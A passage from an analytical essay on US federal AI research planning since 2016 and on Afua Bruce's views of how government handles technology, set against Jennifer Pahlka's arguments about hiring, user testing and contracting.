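The 2016 work continued most clearly through the research plan. In 2018 the Trump administration set up the NSTC's Select Committee on AI, whose members were more senior than those of the AI subcommittee. The subcommittee continued past the end of its original charter. According to an update from the Select Committee (AI Select Committee, 2018), the committee was still giving the subcommittee tasks late that year, and a NITRD working group on AI was drafting a new version of the research plan. The 2016 task force had suggested such a group.

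The result was the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan: 2019 Update* (2019). The reviewers kept the seven 2016 strategies, according to MeriTalk (2019). They added an eighth, on government partnerships with universities, companies and allies (EPIC, *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan*, 2019). An Obama-era research agenda thus became part of President Trump's American AI Initiative with few structural changes.

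Congress then gave the arrangement a legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. The act required the OSTP director to establish or designate an interagency AI committee through the NSTC. It also required the committee to write a strategic plan and update it at least every three years, whereas a president could previously have let the plan lapse.

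The Biden administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* in May 2023, again through the Select Committee. According to NITRD's summary, the reviewers found the 2019 strategies broadly valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration. The case for public funding was still that other sectors would not solve certain problems on their own. But the emphasis had moved towards risk. To gain the benefits of AI, the country "must first work to manage its risks", according to NITRD's page on the update.

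In April 2025, under the second Trump administration, OSTP asked the public how to revise the 2023 version of the plan so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader in AI", according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to Request for Information* (2025). That July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new research plan. If the three-year limit runs from the 2023 update, the next version was due by May 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist.

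The Action Plan followed from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025, and its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). It is not a successor to the 2016 documents. It does call for high-quality scientific datasets and wider access to computing power, as AIP (2025) reported, and the 2016 task force also wanted shared data. But researchers ask every administration for such things, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

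The same caution applies to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). Its list of critical technologies includes "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness", according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), and both resemble topics in the 2016 safety strategy. The CHIPS and Science Act requires such a document after each National Security Strategy. The 2026 document promises more detailed strategies for individual technologies, but one for AI would not necessarily be the missing research plan.

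Federal money for AI has grown without a new plan. AI and quantum computing led the research priorities that OSTP and the budget office sent to agencies for fiscal year 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In July 2026 the administration told Congress that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science, according to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). But total federal funding for scientific research was set to fall in 2027, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The 2016 task force wanted steady support for long-term work, and AI research draws on mathematics, psychology and other fields that could lose money in a general cut.

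The jobs report had no standing committee to maintain it and no law requiring an update. Its larger proposals needed approval from Congress, which Republicans had controlled since January 2015. They also gained the presidency in January 2017. The report had proposed lowering the amount a person could leave to heirs free of estate tax, but the tax law President Trump signed in December 2017 roughly doubled it. The 2025 Action Plan calls for retraining workers displaced by AI, but it contains nothing like the report's package of wage insurance, stronger unions and higher taxes on capital.

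## What Bruce says government does well and badly with technology

Bruce does not seem to have published a full account of how government handles technology. Her views come from short interviews, a conference talk, a few articles and a co-written book, all from after she left the White House. By then she worked mainly with non-profits, and many of her remarks are about them.

Her most direct statement on government is in a profile by TheBridge, a network for people in technology, policy and politics. The profile is undated but mentions the book, which came out in March 2022. The interviewer asked what innovators could learn from policymakers and vice versa, and Bruce answered each question in two sentences.

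### What government does well

Bruce first answered that government "typically has to design policy for all of society", while innovators can pick the groups they serve. She thought companies could learn to design for more people and could tie their work to a public service mission. In *Prioritizing Public Interest with Afua Bruce*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, she added that serving everyone is difficult engineering because the service has to work on a poor connection, at any hour and from anywhere.

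This praise is for a duty that governments often fail to meet. In *The Tech That Comes Next* (2022), Bruce and Amy Sample Ward, who runs the non-profit technology organisation NTEN, retell a case from the academic Virginia Eubanks in which a state-run health benefits system began removing members automatically. Many of the removals were wrong, and the members had to find out what had happened and enrol again.

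Bruce also credits the government with expertise. She told the careers podcast On the Job (*The Unlikely Journey of a Civic-Minded Tech Ninja*, 2021) that federal agencies have many people with long experience in both policy and technology in their fields. She called it "pretty awesome" to bring such people together and produce something that could guide future investment. This is her fullest public description of the National Science and Technology Council's work. She was praising an organisation whose staff she had directed, and the interviewer did not press her about its weaknesses.

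Bruce's last point in the government's favour is its persistence, which she saw at the FBI. She told TheBridge that she had seen agents close investigations that took years, despite new leaders, other cases and administrative work. She found the same persistence useful in technology policy, where people are tempted to chase new projects instead of finishing dull ones.

Bruce was describing what she had learned from the agents, not claiming that agencies generally finish what they start. An investigation has a responsible agent and a clear end, but a policy often lacks both. The 2016 research plan had committees, and later a law, to keep it going, while the jobs proposals had neither.

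### Trials and user tests

Bruce advised policymakers to experiment and revise before they launch a programme at full scale, and to test it thoroughly with users, "not just input and comments". She presented both points as things policymakers could learn, so the criticism is only implied. She gave no examples, but the obvious one is healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, which broke down when it opened to the public in 2013.

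Government does sometimes work this way. The 2016 drone rule, for example, started with tight limits that the aviation agency planned to relax. Trials are harder when the law entitles everyone to the same treatment. An agency can test a new application form on a few hundred people, but it cannot easily pay unemployment benefit to only half of those who qualify and compare them with the rest. So the duty to serve everyone, which Bruce counts as a strength, is also one reason governments launch things at full scale.

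The distinction between comments and user tests is the more useful of her two points. An agency can learn from comments what people think of a proposal, but it needs user tests to see whether they can do what the proposal requires. Someone might approve of a benefits form and still be unable to complete it. Comments also come only from people who choose to submit them, whereas testers can seek out people who would never answer a public notice.

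Bruce has not publicly applied this distinction to the 2016 AI policy report. The AI subcommittee gathered outside views through workshops and a Request for Information, both forms of input and comment. This was reasonable for most of its questions, since nobody can run a user test on a forecast of General AI or a list of research priorities.

Some of the recommendations did have users, however, including the one on spending federal grants only on sufficiently transparent AI systems. The subcommittee could have given a draft to a few grant officers and asked them to apply it to real requests, such as those for software that predicts reoffending. The officers would soon have asked how much transparency was sufficient. Critics at Oxford raised much the same problem after publication, when it was too late to change the text.

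### Getting technologists into government

*The Tech That Comes Next* is mainly about non-profits but also addresses policymakers. Sample Ward and Bruce do not expect any policymaker to be an expert on policy, technology and every social problem. They want policymakers to involve more people and bring technical knowledge into the process. They also want non-profits to form coalitions to argue for what they need, and some technologists to work alongside policymakers.

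They call it "untenable to leave key policy decisions to individual technologists", who cannot see all the uses and effects of what they build. The book also gives examples of data, security and privacy laws that need to change to protect vulnerable people, according to the description on the bookseller Tertulia's site.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier had made the same diagnosis in the World Economic Forum's *We must bridge the gap between technology and policymaking* (2019). He compared technologists and policymakers to the scientists and literary intellectuals whom C. P. Snow described in 1959 as two separate cultures. In the Pondering AI interview, Afua Bruce said she had been in some rooms where people thought the right technology would solve everything, and in others where they thought the right policy would. She also complained about non-profits that make their technical decisions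 in one place and their programme decisions in another.

Part of the problem is that technical careers in government are hard to find and follow. In February 2021 Bruce told Code for America that she wanted common job titles and descriptions, and more training in government technology. She was especially proud of helping launch the Public Interest Technology University Network, which trains students for such work.

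*Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, from rebuilding.tech, independently supports the point about titles. It notes that agencies may advertise a technical job in AI policy as "IT Specialist", which the right candidates could easily overlook. It also says that, for 90 per cent of open positions, the human resources staff who evaluate applicants have no background in the subject. Clearer titles would help candidates find the jobs but would not give evaluators that background.

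Bruce also wants people to move between sectors more easily. She said in 2026 that if she were redesigning careers, people could spend a few years in a company, move to government or a non-profit, and then go back. She objects to the idea that public interest work is something to do before starting a real job. Her own career has followed this pattern of moving between sectors. In the Forté Foundation's *From IBM, the White House, and FBI to New America*, an interview from her time at New America, she said she had given herself "the freedom to change my career plans". The interview does not discuss how government handles technology.

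People who leave a government job after two years take much of what they have learned with them, a drawback of moving between sectors that Bruce does not discuss. Her own White House post was a two-year assignment, according to On the Job. The FBI agents she admired could finish long cases because they stayed. An agency that relied on short-term technologists would need enough permanent ones to keep its projects going.

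The government would also need to persuade people that the jobs will last. Moynihan points out in *Government can't attract tech talent while Trump is pushing them out* that the second Trump administration dismantled 18F and the US Digital Service, two technology teams that had hired heavily from industry. Technologists elsewhere in government lost their jobs in mass firings of probationary employees or were offered money to leave. Better job titles will not do much to attract engineers who have seen this happen.

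### Jennifer Pahlka's diagnosis

Bruce says little about how government buys software or how much technical skill it has lost to contractors. These are major themes for Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America, served as a deputy US chief technology officer under Obama and helped rescue healthcare.gov.

In the Niskanen Center's *How government can succeed in the digital age with Jennifer Pahlka*, Pahlka describes agencies that have added new systems and policies to old ones for decades, until the result became unworkable. Lawmakers pass laws that nobody can implement. Civil servants have to deliver results, but their jobs depend on following rigid procedures. Statecraft's *How to Actually Implement a Policy*, another interview with Pahlka, covers the failures of federal contractors and hiring that takes nine months.

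When agencies contract out technology work, they have to describe a product in detail before anybody has built it. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential* argues that agencies can rarely do this fully, so they and their contractors have to revise the work as they go. Each unexpected change adds cost and time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, state agencies without their own technologists were slow to adapt when they had to work out who qualified for new benefits, such as summer food aid for children.

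Bruce's advice has a gap, because user testing is worth much more to an agency with the skills and freedom to act on the results. Suppose an agency tests a new benefits form and finds that a third of applicants misunderstand one question. If its own staff built the form, they can reword the question that afternoon. If a contractor built it to a fixed specification, the agency may have to negotiate and pay for the change, and may decide to keep the bad question.

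But a skilled in-house team still needs to test the form with applicants. If the engineers never watch an applicant use it, they will build it faster but still ask the wrong question.

The two differ more on remedies. Bruce mostly wants to add people and steps to policymaking, while Pahlka often wants to remove rules. In testimony to the US Senate, Pahlka (2024) urged lawmakers to help agencies build their own capacity, often by asking "what mandates and controls might be removed, rather than added". She thought President Biden's executive order on AI struck a reasonable balance but worried that agencies would apply its safeguards to harmless uses, such as software that reads the handwriting on envelopes.

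Bruce presents testing with users as a skill that policymakers should learn, and Pahlka could accept that. Bruce does not propose a rule that every agency must test every system. Such a rule could go wrong in the same way, with staff running token tests to satisfy an auditor.

### Whether more consultation means more delay

Pahlka's concern leads to a broader objection to Bruce's position, which is that consulting more groups slows down a government that is already slow, because each group has to be found, heard and answered. Well-organised opponents can also use the process to delay a policy they dislike, and the people Bruce most wants to include are often the least able to take part.

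In the abstract for *Seeing opportunity in structure*, her talk at a digital government conference in November 2021, Bruce says that the common view of agencies as rigid and slow "isn't inaccurate", but that people can still bring about change inside them. *The Tech That Comes Next* also recognises that delay does harm, and quotes the technologist Lyel Resner, who says that social problems earn interest, like a debt.

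Her distinction between comments and user tests is a good answer to this point. A user test doesn't require anyone to agree, and a small team can watch a dozen people struggle with a form, correct the form and try again within a week or two. Testing may also save time later, because members whom the health benefits system wrongly removed had to do a lot of work to get back in, and someone at the agency presumably had to process their claims.

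The reply is weaker for the rest of her programme, because coalitions and wider participation in policymaking take time, and Bruce has not explained who should decide when the participants disagree. She comes closest in the 2026 interview, with the example of Rescuing Leftover Cuisine, a non-profit that delivers surplus restaurant food to people who need it. It hired a consulting company to build its software, and volunteers, restaurant owners and community members could submit requests and see whether the designers had adopted them.

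This arrangement seems sensible because people can see what happened to their request without being able to block everyone else's. But nearly everyone involved in a food charity wants the food to arrive, while a policy on policing or taxes has determined opponents, and showing them a list of rejected requests will not resolve the dispute.

### Bruce on AI

Most of what Bruce says about AI follows from her general view of technology. She told Croll (2022), in *The future of tech… isn't tech*, that "technology isn't neutral" because people build it on existing systems and ideas. The book's example is the automatic tap of the late 1980s, which did not work for people with dark skin because the manufacturers had not tested it on any. It also mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was producing racist messages within a day.

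Bruce discussed the book at Harvard on 18 May 2022 with Sue Hendrickson and Amritha Jayanti. The summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Tech That Comes Next* (2022) lists policymakers among the groups that could speed up change, but does not quote Bruce on what they should do.

A year later she wrote an essay on AI and public interest technology, a field she defines as the intersection of technology, people and policy. In an extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *Public Interest Tech Principles Can Shape the Future of Data Science*, she says that AI will change how industries and community organisations operate, and that making those changes "more positive than negative" will take sustained work, new ways of training practitioners, and usable recommendations and tools.

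In Purdue University's *Purdue ECE alumna featured in Spring 2023 issue of Purdue Alumnus* (2023), Bruce linked governments' growing use of data to opportunities for technologists to serve the public. One of the article's examples is a foster-care system that gets more children into safe, approved homes.

In Bruce's next article on AI, *Why Small Businesses Must Not Get Left Behind In The AI Boom*, Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025) argue that small firms need help to adopt AI safely. Camille Stewart Gloster was deputy national cyber director at the White House from 2022 to 2024. The two cite United Nations figures that micro, small and medium-sized firms make up 90 per cent of businesses and produce half of the world's output. In one survey covering regions such as Britain, Ireland and Canada, only about one in ten small and medium-sized firms used AI tools regularly.

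Many small firms supply larger ones, so a small firm with an insecure AI system can put its customers at risk too. The two therefore want large companies and AI providers to pay for training and support, and investors and philanthropists to fund training in how to choose and buy AI. They also ask universities and civil society groups to help with courses and audits. The article opens with international talks on AI governance, but they do not ask governments to do anything.

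That is a surprising omission from two former White House officials. A large company has a reason to help its own suppliers, but much less to help the millions of small firms it does not deal with. If it trains them, its competitors share the benefit. The 2016 research plan's argument for public funding applies here too.

Bruce's most detailed remarks on AI are in the 2026 interview, where nearly all her examples are non-profits. She wants organisations to design with people instead of for them. She compares the usual mistake to planning family holidays alone on a spreadsheet, which she did until she was surprised to find that her relatives did not want to follow the plan. She now asks for their requests first. In the book, Sample Ward and Bruce argue that communities also need long-term ownership of the tools, including the ability to change them or turn them off.

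Her example of testing is Quill.org, an education non-profit she has worked with. It wanted to move its software from an older kind of AI to generative AI. Teachers on its council created much of the training data, so the model would learn from real classroom experience rather than the internet as a whole. Quill then ran manual and automated tests, and tried the product with teachers and other customers before releasing it widely. Bruce says the results have been very good but gives no figures. She also stresses that the work took a lot of money, which came from large philanthropies, so most non-profits could not copy it.

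She also wants organisations to measure both how well a system runs and what happens to people. A mental health charity might track how quickly it answers emails, but it should also count how many people receive help and how many say they feel better. She takes a similar point from Catherine Nakalembe of the University of Maryland, who uses AI to predict droughts in Africa and has observed that predicting a drought doesn't install a water pump.

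Bruce does not oppose AI or using it to save time. In the same interview, she describes a fellow volunteer who insisted on adding up a spreadsheet cell by cell because the work was "a labor of love", and she thinks charities lose too much time that way. But she has taken calls from donors who want to pay for AI to "solve" the non-profit sector but struggle to say what kind of AI they mean or which non-profits they have asked.

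Bruce appears to have taken no public position on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause deaths on a huge scale or escape human control. *The Tech That Comes Next* lists fears of robots taking over the world, "fueled by movies and imaginations", among people's feelings about technology. The wording sounds sceptical, but the book does not go on to assess those fears, and it came out before ChatGPT. When the host of On the Job joked about a robot apocalypse in 2021, Bruce replied only that her goal was to use AI "in service of humanity".

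Asked in All Tech Is Human's *How Afua Bruce is Helping to Co-Create a Better Tech Future* to name the biggest issue in technology and society, Bruce chose the exclusion of some communities from designing and building it. She sits on the board of Black in AI and on an advisory council at the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to a National Urban League biography. Someone could hold these priorities and still worry about AI catastrophe, so they do not reveal her view of it. She ended the 2026 interview by insisting that "we still have time", by which she meant time to make technology more inclusive and organisations more effective, not time before AI might become dangerous.
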